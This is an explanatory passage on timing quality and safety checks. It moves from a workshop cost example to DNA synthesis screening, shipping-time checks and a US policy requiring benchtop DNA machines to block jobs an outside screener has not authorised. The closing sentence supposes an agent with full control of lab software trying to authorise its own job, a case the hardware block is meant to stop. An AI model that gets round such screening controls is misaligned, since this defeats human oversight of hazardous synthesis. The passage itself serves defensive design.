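Reviewing a job before production can save the cost of making the wrong product, and inspecting the finished product before shipping can catch errors that the review missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are wrong and each costs 100 euros to make. With only a final inspection that catches 75% of errors, the workshop spends 2,000 euros on wrong products and ships five of them. If an earlier review stops 12 of the 20 jobs, the workshop spends 800 euros on eight wrong products, and the same inspection misses two.

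The example assumes that the final inspection catches errors the first review missed as reliably as it catches other errors, which is more likely if the inspector measures the part instead of rereading the drawing. The person doing the final check is also under pressure to approve the part, because by then the workshop has paid for the material and the courier may be waiting. The person who releases the part should have the authority to hold it without justifying a missed delivery.

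The timing of the checks matters more for DNA. The supplier has the whole sequence before it makes anything, so waiting for the finished molecule adds little to the comparison with the list of dangerous sequences. A laboratory test can confirm that the molecule matches the order, but a correctly made dangerous sequence would pass. Making one piece first, as a workshop does, would be a mistake because that piece may be the hazard. The supplier should resolve a flagged order before production.

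Shipping is still a useful last chance to stop an order if something has changed since the earlier checks. The supplier may have learned that someone stole the customer's login, or that the delivery address differs from the one it verified. Software can check for such changes just before the parcel leaves and refer only the affected orders to a person. After that, the supplier may be able to recall the parcel, but it no longer controls who opens it.

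Benchtop machines remove this last chance because they make the DNA inside the customer's laboratory. The new US policy therefore requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This resembles the tokens in the trapped-ion laboratory, except that an outside screener decides which jobs may run. If the machine enforces the block, an agent with full control of the laboratory's own software couldn't authorise its own job.
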